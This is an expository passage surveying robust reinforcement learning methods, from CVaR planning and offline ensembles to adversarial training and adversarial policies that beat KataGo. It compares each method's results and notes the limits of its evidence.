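Five years earlier, Rigter and colleagues had tested the Bayesian method of guarding against both kinds of uncertainty, which applies CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In the first of two test problems, a gambler starts with 10 and may bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The probability of winning is fixed but unknown. Its prior is a beta distribution with a mean of 10/11, with most of its weight close to 1 and a little close to 0, so the gambler will probably win most bets but might lose nearly all of them.

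In the second problem, a car crosses a road network with four types of road. The distribution of travel times for each type is unknown, and the car learns about it along the way. The car receives a reward of 80 for arriving and loses 1 for each unit of time.

The comparison included a planner that maximises expected return while learning, and a risk-averse planner that replaces the prior with a single average MDP. Each method ran for 2,000 episodes. In the table, each risk-averse planner uses the level shown in the column.

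| Planner | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: mean | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, with the full prior | 9.98 | 10.00 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR, with the averaged model | 0 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Expected return, with the full prior | 0 | 59.4 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

In the betting game, the first planner almost never bets and keeps its 10. The second planner bets, and it loses everything in the worst 3% of episodes, because averaging the prior removes the correlation between losses. In the averaged model, each round is an independent loss with probability 1/11, so the probability of six losses in a row is about one in 1.8 million. Under the prior, it is 1.9%, because a first loss is strong evidence that the game is hopeless.

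The advantage did not appear in every test. With the betting game's level set to 20%, the two risk-averse planners scored 20.1 and 19.3, a gap smaller than the standard errors of about 1. In the driving problem, the risk-averse planner with the averaged model did no better in the worst fifth of episodes than the planner that ignored risk but learned during the drive, so adapting helped about as much as being cautious.

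Rigter and colleagues drew the true environment for each episode from the same prior that the planner used. The results therefore show protection against bad luck and bad environments in the right proportions when the prior is correct, but not what happens when it is wrong. The claim that the algorithm is near-optimal in the betting game should also be read with caution, because the benchmark was a value-iteration method with the same flaw in its CVaR decomposition. The measured returns don't depend on that flaw.

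### Learning from a fixed dataset

Specifying a prior over every possible environment is impractical for a walking robot. In *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes therefore replaced the prior with an ensemble of neural networks trained on a fixed dataset, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, 1R2R, samples possible next states from the whole ensemble, keeps those with the lowest estimated values and trains the policy on them. The penalty for uncertainty follows from the spread of the samples. If the networks' predictions are normally distributed and the value changes linearly with the next state, at rate K, then

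CVaR at level 0.1 = average value − 1.75 · |K| · √(σ_A² + σ_E²),

where σ_A is the spread within each network and σ_E the spread between their averages. Randomness of 3 and ignorance of 4 give the same penalty as randomness of 5 and no ignorance. The method thus estimates both parts and then deliberately treats them alike, on the grounds that a bad outcome is worth avoiding whatever its source.

Two of the test problems are random: converting currency at a fluctuating exchange rate before a deadline, and choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients whose response varies. The algorithms compared include RAMBO and CODAC. RAMBO, another algorithm from Rigter's thesis, trains the model itself to be pessimistic where data are scarce but maximises expected return. CODAC handles scarce data and risk with separate techniques. Scores are on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

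| Method | Currency: worst tenth | Currency: mean | HIV: worst tenth | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

The currency columns clearly show that a method can be robust to model error without being robust to random outcomes. RAMBO is built to withstand an inaccurate model, and it has one of the best average scores. In its worst tenth of runs, however, it does no better than a method with no protection, because the risk comes from the exchange rate rather than from a lack of data. Removing the ensemble from 1R2R has little effect here, while removing risk aversion halves the tail score.

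Deterministic robot simulations have no random outcomes, so risk aversion can help there only by keeping the policy close to the data. When the dataset came from random behaviour, removing either the risk aversion or the ensemble made training break down for two of the three simulated robots. Results in the deterministic tests were also a poor guide to results in the random ones. The algorithm IQL averaged 94.7 on one dataset for a hopping robot, but its CVaR at level 0.1 was about −0.6 on the corresponding dataset where random forces pushed the robot.

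The case for 1R2R is weaker where data are scarce, because Rigter and colleagues chose its settings for each dataset by testing them in the real environment, as they did for most of the competing methods. An engineer with only a fixed dataset can't run those tests to find out how cautious the method should be.

The more recent *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) replaces the ensemble's minimum with sets that track how the critics' estimates vary together, such as an ellipsoid around their average. Taking the lowest estimate separately for each action can produce a combination of low values that no single critic gives. Suppose one critic's estimates are 7 for the icy path and 1 for the dry path, and another's are 1 and 7. Both critics value a coin toss between the paths at 4, but taking the minimum for each path values it at 1.

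The improvement is largest when data are scarce. With 1,000 recorded transitions from a simulated lunar lander, replacing the separate minimums with an ellipsoid raised the average score from 69 to 97. With 100,000 transitions, it raised the score only from 98 to 104. The gap should narrow with more data if the set represents ignorance of the dynamics.

Chenreddy and Delage also varied the risk attitude of the operator who collected the data. A cautious operator who replaces machines early, for example, leaves no record of how worn machines behave. In their tests, the operator's risk attitude changed scores by only a few points, much less than the size of the dataset did. All these scores are average returns in the environment that produced the data, so they are evidence that a method learns well from limited data, but not that it avoids rare disasters or copes with changed dynamics.

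### Randomised simulators and policies that adapt

Engineers who can simulate a robot often train it on many simulators at once. In domain randomisation, they draw properties such as friction or mass at random for each training run and reward the policy for its average performance. This is the Bayesian objective, with the engineers' chosen ranges as the prior. It does not optimise worst-case performance, although practitioners commonly describe the resulting policies as robust.

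Suppose the delivery robot trains on simulators in which the slip chance is either 5% or 35%, with equal probability. A policy without memory should always take the ice, which returns 5 on average across the simulators but only 2.75 on a real robot that slips 35% of the time. A policy with memory can stop taking the ice after enough falls, which raises the long-run average to about 5.6.

This benefit depends on drawing the friction once per run, because if it is redrawn during the run, the robot has no fixed value to learn. Two training programmes with the same range of friction can therefore produce quite different robots, and readers can't tell from the range alone which to expect.

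In the best-known hardware test, from 2019, OpenAI trained a policy with memory entirely in randomised simulators, then used it to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a physical robot hand. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in about 20% of attempts and those needing 15 rotations in about 60%. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through a simulated run, it slowed down and then sped up again, which is good evidence that it was adapting. The success rates show that one real hand was close enough to the simulated ones for the policy to work some of the time. They can't show that the policy would cope with every hand in the simulated range, and they are even weaker evidence about faults that the simulators left out.

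### Optimal in every training environment

A policy trained to be optimal in every available environment can still do poorly in new ones, even when they come from the same source. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show why in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*.

In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map, which works whenever it reads the map correctly. With enough practice it reads every training map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in every training zoo. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is the better policy for a new zoo, because the robot doesn't know whether it will read that zoo's map correctly. This is true even though following the map is better in every zoo whose map it can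 read.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the situation as an epistemic POMDP, in which the robot sees its full state but not which environment it is in. Each test episode is then like a draw from the environments consistent with the training data, and the policy with the best expected test return takes into account that the robot doesn't know which one was drawn. They prove that a policy that is optimal in many of the plausible environments, but not all, can do arbitrarily badly on average. They also prove that the best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every plausible environment.

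Suppose a robot faces the door with two buttons and is 80% sure that the left one opens it. In each possible environment, the optimal policy presses only the button that works. A robot that always presses left has a 20% chance of never getting in. A robot with memory can try left and then right, which takes 1.2 presses on average. A robot without memory does best by choosing at random each time, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs, a rule that Ghosh and colleagues derive for this kind of problem. It then presses left two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 presses on average, compared with 2 if it chooses left 80% of the time or tosses a fair coin.

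A standard algorithm made this mistake in an experiment with images of clothing. The agent had to identify what an image showed and could keep guessing until it was right. It learned from a limited set of images to give one answer for each image. On new images, it repeated its wrong answers indefinitely and did worse than the same network with a rule that eliminated answers already tried.

Ghosh and colleagues then trained agents on 200 levels of each of four video games and tested them on new levels. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy can still take any action that at least one of the four favours. LEEP scored higher than a standard algorithm on new levels of three games and about the same on the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard algorithm's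 score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than random play, while LEEP's did not. These tests measure average performance on levels from the same generator, so a policy could do well on them and still fail on every level of some rare type. They also don't cover levels from a different generator.

### Luck that looks like skill

The opposite mistake is to treat a random outcome as something the agent can bring about. Some offline imitation methods label each recorded run with its return, train a network to predict the actions that go with a given return, and then condition it on a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this can fail badly in random environments.

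Suppose gusts knock the delivery robot over on 40% of icy crossings, so the icy path returns 2 on average and the dry path 4. In the records, every run with a return of 8 went over the ice. A network given a target return of 8 will therefore choose the ice and average 2. If the ice were instead always slippery or always safe, and the records came from the same robot, copying the successful runs would be sensible, because a crossing that worked once would work again. The returns alone don't distinguish these cases.

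Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups runs independently of how the random events turned out and labels each run with its group's average return. Every icy run is then labeled 2 and every dry run 4, so a request for the highest available return leads to the dry path. In tests that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four, ESPER's returns were much closer to those requested. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) pursued the same aim by training the network to condition only on the parts of the future that the agent can influence.

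These corrections account for luck but not for scarce data. If the records contain three icy crossings and none of them ended in a fall, the average for the group is 8, and the robot will still take the ice. The Connect Four result also concerns random transitions rather than an adversary, because the opponent played partly at random and did not adjust to the learner.

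## Experiments with trained adversaries and purposeful opponents

A second network that learns to make the agent fail is a harder test than the fixed Connect Four opponent. Researchers have used such adversaries to make policies more robust during training and to attack policies already trained, and the attacks have succeeded far more often than the training results suggest.

### Two networks trained in turn

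*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats simulator errors as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as if something were pushing back at its feet. The method (RARL) therefore trains an adversary to push on chosen points of the robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, instead of listing every way the simulator might be wrong.

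At every time step, the agent and the adversary observe the state and act simultaneously. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so the two play a zero-sum stochastic game in which the agent should maximise its worst-case return. Solving this game exactly is infeasible for a robot with continuous movements, so the algorithm trains the agent for several rounds against a frozen adversary, then freezes the agent and trains the adversary, and repeats this for hundreds of cycles. A limit on the adversary's force sets the difficulty. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always stop the robot, which then learns nothing useful.

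Pinto and colleagues motivated RARL with CVaR over transition kernels. They argued that the adversary steers training towards the worst few per cent of trajectories, with the limit on its force taking the place of the percentage. This is an analogy, not a proven equality like the ones for CVaR. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) objected that RARL optimises only the expected return and does not model risk.

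### What a heavier robot tests

Much of the evidence for RARL comes from tests without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task and then changed the robot's mass or the friction of its contacts. The RARL policies kept more of their return than policies trained without an adversary, and for two of the robots they did so under most combinations of mass and friction.

Each of these tests uses a static kernel, because the new mass or friction stays the same for the whole run. The results are good evidence of how a policy copes with the masses and frictions tested, but we can infer little from them about how it would cope with an opponent who chooses each push according to what the robot is doing.

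Extra mass and a trained adversary disturb a robot in different ways. Suppose the real robot is 25% heavier than the simulated one, which has mass m. On level ground without friction, a motor force F accelerates the real robot at F/(1.25m). To slow the simulated robot by the same amount, an adversary would have to add a force of −0.2F at every moment. The adversary that Pinto and colleagues trained against a cart balancing a pole instead pushed the pole further in the direction it had begun to tilt. A policy that copes with the extra mass could therefore still fail against the adversary.

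Pinto and colleagues also froze each finished policy, trained a new adversary against it, and found that policies trained with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) performed better than ordinary ones. This supports the claim that RARL makes policies more resistant to that kind of attack, but it doesn't establish a minimum return for either type of policy.

### Why a weak adversary certifies nothing

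If an adversary has learned a strategy σ̂, then for any policy π

min_σ E[G | π, σ] ≤ E[G | π, σ̂].

Apart from sampling error, the return measured against a particular adversary is an upper bound on the worst-case return. A stronger adversary may reduce the return further, and the experiment doesn't show by how much. A formal certificate gives a lower bound on the return that holds within the model.

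The gap can become large when the two sides take turns training. Suppose the delivery robot and the person who pushes it over each learn the best response to the other's latest choice.

| Who has just trained | Robot's path | Person's position | Robot's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Ice | Ice | −7 |
| Robot | Dry | Ice | 4 |
| Person | Dry | Dry | −11 |
| Robot | Ice | Dry | 8 |
| Person | Ice | Ice | −7 |

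The cycle never converges. If the engineers stop after one of the robot's turns, they will report a return of 4 or 8, but the policy that earned 4 guarantees only −11, and the one that earned 8 guarantees only −7. No policy in this game can guarantee more than −1.5.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained several agents to control simulated robots, each with its own adversary, and then swapped the adversaries. Every agent did well against the adversary it had trained with and very badly against the others. All the adversaries had the same powers, so any of them could have appeared in any agent's training.

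Their explanation uses a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. A single adversary usually blows from a predictable direction in each state, so the robot learns to lean into the wind. If the wind then drops or comes from the other side, leaning can topple the robot.

### Several adversaries at once

Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy was to train the agent with a population of adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. Each adversary could add its own movements to the agent's, up to a quarter of the agent's range. In the final tests there was no adversary, but some parts of the robot's body had high friction and others low, in eight fixed combinations. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

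| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries clearly beat training against a single adversary on the first two robots, but made almost no difference on the third. Domain randomisation, which varied mass and friction during training, came first on two robots and last on the half-cheetah.

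On the half-cheetah, domain randomisation did badly even on the range it had trained on, averaging 3,864 while the policy trained without any disturbance averaged 5,659. Domain randomisation is meant to maximise the average over that range, so the training must have failed to find the best policy for its own objective. The policy had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of other friction levels. With a different friction range, domain randomisation became the most robust method on this robot, so the failure isn't evidence against averaging in general.

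In the swap test, agents trained with three adversaries also performed well against the adversaries of other agents. But each score was an average over three adversaries, which can hide one that does great damage. Also, none of the adversaries had trained against the agent it faced in the test.

A more basic limitation of averaging is that it also leaves the robot open to an opponent who exploits its policy. Suppose the delivery robot trains with two people, one who always stands on the ice and one who always stands on the dry path, and meets each half the time. The ice then returns 0.5 on average and the dry path −3.5, so the robot learns always to take the ice. A third person who notices this can always stand on the ice and hold the robot's return to −7. Choosing adversaries at random gives the robot a prior over opponents, so it maximises a Bayesian average. If it instead maximised its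 return against whichever of the two people did more damage, it would choose its path by tossing a coin and guarantee an expected return of −1.5.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) focused training on the most damaging members of a group of adversaries. It tested each finished policy by freezing it and training new adversaries against it from ten random starting points. The method held up better than averaging over a population of adversaries. A variant that updated every adversary in the group did poorly even against the worst adversary it had trained with.

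### Noise, ignorance and an adversary in one model

Most of these methods don't separate the three reasons why a transition can be uncertain. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each its own term:

s′ = f(s, a, ā) + ω.

Here ω is random noise, f is an unknown function the agent must learn, and ā is the adversary's action. The agent averages over the noise and plans for the worst the adversary can do. It estimates f with a margin of error that shrinks as data arrive.

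In each episode, the algorithm picks the agent's policy by assuming the most favourable f within the margin, which encourages the agent to explore where f is uncertain. The algorithm picks the adversary's policy by assuming the least favourable f. Both policies then run on the real system, and the new data narrow the margin. At the end, the algorithm outputs the policy with the best worst-case return under the least favourable f.

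Curi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this policy's worst-case return is close to the best achievable after enough episodes. The proof assumes that the margins are correct, that the dynamics and policies are smooth, and that the algorithm solves the planning problem exactly. Their bound on the number of episodes grows exponentially with episode length. The experiments use neural networks, which solve the planning problem only approximately, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The method also requires the adversary to act on the real system during training. For a car's brakes, this would mean training on surfaces that the adversary selects.

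The experiments cover three settings. In the first, the adversary applies forces to the robot. In the second, it partly controls the robot's motors. The third has no active opponent, but a mass may differ between training and testing. For the first setting, Curi and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes.

On a pole-balancing task, the population method and a simplified version of Curi and colleagues' algorithm both kept the pole up against the adversary they had trained with, but failed against the new one. Only the full algorithm succeeded against the new adversary. A method with no protection often had a good average return but a poor worst-case return. RARL and the population method did badly overall, but they trained for only 1,000 episodes, and Curi and colleagues attribute their scores to a need for more data. The comparison therefore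 doesn't show that these methods would fail with full training.

In the simplified version of the third setting, the adversary quickly settled on a small mass for the pole and never changed it. The agent learned to balance that pole but did poorly with others. When an adversary stops exploring, the agent trains on a single transition kernel, much as it would in an ordinary simulator.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

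*Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots, argues that giving the adversary the negative of the robot's reward can leave the adversary too weak and the robot overfitted to it. The paper therefore gives the adversary a separate reward for causing safety failures.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) avoid worst-case training in *AdaRL*, arguing that it takes a lot of computation and makes policies too cautious. Their method limits the policy's complexity and draws transition kernels at random from a set around a reference model. They report better results than several robust methods on simulated robots, and describe their aim as robustness to epistemic uncertainty. However, as their equations define it, the method draws a new kernel at every step, so it suits a resampled kernel rather than an unknown but fixed quantity such as a robot's mass.

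*Taming the Adversary* (2026) trains controllers to balance poles against learned adversaries, then removes the adversaries and tests the controllers under a constant sideways force or with changed masses. The paper is unusually clear that both tests measure transfer to new conditions, not resistance to the adversary used in training.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, replaced the force-applying adversary with two kinds of reweighting. Their method, RAPO, starts with a collection of simulators that differ in properties such as mass and friction. It gives simulator k a weight proportional to

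ρ(k) · exp(−β h(k)),

where ρ(k) is its prior weight and h(k) is how well the current policy does there. A larger β puts more weight on the simulators in which the policy struggles. Suppose the delivery robot trains on two simulators with equal prior weight, one with a 5% slip chance and one with 35%, where the icy path is worth 7.25 and 2.75. With β = 0.25, the slippery simulator's weight rises from 50% to 75%, the value of the ice falls from 5 to about 3.9, and the robot chooses the dry path.

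The second reweighting applies to single transitions. The method draws several possible next states and gives more weight to the worse ones, much as the entropic risk measure does. A small network predicts how strong this reweighting should be. The method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both reweightings, so it can't give weight to a transition that none of its simulators produces.

Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with four other methods on a simulated drone that carries a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The changed conditions had a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and random forces up to twice as strong.

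| Method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, changed conditions | Crashes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (PPO) | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst simulated cases) | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The tracking errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they are. RAPO's advantage is therefore probably larger than the error column shows. The crash rates are also imprecise. Kim and Sreenath say they used 20 episodes, but the reported rates of 12% and 16% don't correspond to whole numbers of crashes in 20 episodes. Even with no crashes in 20 flights, the true crash rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

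The paper describes randomness as outside the method's scope and says these tests assess generalisation to changed conditions, since the load and cable stay fixed during each flight. The random forces vary from step to step, but nobody chooses them to bring the drone down. "Adversarial" in the method's name refers to how it trains. The results are evidence of how it performs with heavier loads, longer cables and stronger random gusts.

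Benchmark suites have begun to standardise such tests. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, released in 2024, provides six simulated control tasks with set ranges for physical parameters. Robust-Gymnasium, released in 2025, has more than 60 tasks in which disturbances can affect observations, rewards, actions or the dynamics. Shared tests make it harder for researchers to pick conditions that suit their own method. But a score for the worst mass in a range still measures robustness to a fixed unknown kernel. And when a score pools sensor noise with changed dynamics, readers can't tell which of the two a policy can withstand.

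### Opponents that win by falling over

In a game, the opponent's moves partly determine the next state. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that had learned simulated sports through self-play, against copies of themselves. The attack relies on the agent's policy being fixed, which makes the game an ordinary MDP for the opponent, with the agent's behaviour built into the transition kernel. The attacker can then use standard reinforcement learning, and needs to observe the agent's actions but doesn't need access to its network.

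In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker, trained by self-play like the runner, won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. It had been losing because it reacted badly to a sight that never came up in self-play. Sensor error was not the cause, since the blocker really was lying where the runner saw it. The adversary had found one of the rare positions that made the runner fall. Blockers that moved at random or lay still were also unfamiliar to the runner, but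 they won less than 1% of the time.

The attack's success varied across games and opponents. In a sumo game, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel. This kneeling adversary reliably beat one of the three agents but did worse than a normal opponent against the other two. The attack was also much less successful against four-legged robots, whose bodies gave the adversary fewer joints to position.

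Training the runners further against the adversary cut its win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the improved runners and found new adversaries that tripped them and won at least as often as the first. Testing the improved runners only against the first adversary would have made them look safe.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

These runners were not especially skilled, so their failures might have been due to poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

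The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

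| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, but even the low end of the sampling range (roughly 58% to 84%) is above half.

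The adversary is a very poor Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the group. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

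Strong average performance gives little protection against an adversary because an average weights each mistake by how often it occurs. Suppose a Go program badly misjudges a type of position that occurs in one ordinary game in 100,000. Correcting the mistake would raise its win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, so ordinary training provides almost no signal for correcting it. An opponent who can steer every game into that type of position may win every time. Self-play makes such mistakes hard to notice because it rarely produces positions that the program wouldn't bring about itself.

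Players can't always be ranked on a single scale of strength. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's losses to the adversary show that its training had not reached such a strategy.

### Three defences and their next opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000.

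Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had been trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, much like RARL. Third, they replaced KataGo's neural network architecture with a vision transformer, in case the original architecture was causing the blind spot.

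| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
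| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Almost all the other successful attacks used some form of ring. The variants look similar to a human player and are about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one did not prepare it for the next.

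The nine rounds show that testing a program only against a familiar adversary can greatly overstate its robustness. After each defensive round, the program soon beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time. But the separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% as much computation as the program, then won 81% of games at 512 visits.

That adversary's 4% win rate at 4,096 visits could have been just as misleading, by suggesting that the program is almost safe when it searches deeply. The low figure reflected the limits of one attack. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits, sixteen times as much search.

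The defences did have some effect, as attacks took more computation and several worked less well against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it, and over the nine rounds the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences. They suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining weaknesses, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help. Another option is to let the program keep learning while it is under attack, so that the opponent no longer faces a fixed policy.

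### The cost of guarding against nobody

Protecting against an opponent can also reduce performance when no opponent is present. If ordinary training always found the best policy for the undisturbed simulator, adversarial training could at most match that policy's expected return there.

Training often fails to find the best policy, which makes the cost of caution hard to measure. In Pinto and colleagues' undisturbed tests, the best RARL policies scored about 1% lower than the best ordinarily trained policies on two robots, the same on one, and 7% and 8% higher on the other two. The gains show that ordinary training had not found the best policy for those last two robots. Curi and colleagues saw similar gains and suggest that an adversary helps the agent explore. Such a benefit can hide the cost of caution, and better ordinary training might remove the benefit.

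The harm to normal play was clearer in the running game. Runners that trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Runners that trained against both lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from just under half. The training protected them against one adversary, but the next one still beat them. KataGo's developers kept the share of special practice games very small to preserve its strength in normal play.

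Kim and Sreenath prove that the gap between a policy's ordinary value and its worst-case value grows no faster than the square root of the allowed divergence, so engineers can limit the gap by keeping the uncertainty set small.

In the drone experiment, training against an opponent with RARL gave less protection against unknown loads and cables than preparing for them with domain randomisation. With the heavier load and longer cable, RARL crashed on 25% of flights and domain randomisation on 12%. RARL also tracked less accurately in familiar conditions, where its error was 12% higher than that of ordinary training, compared with 4% higher for domain randomisation.
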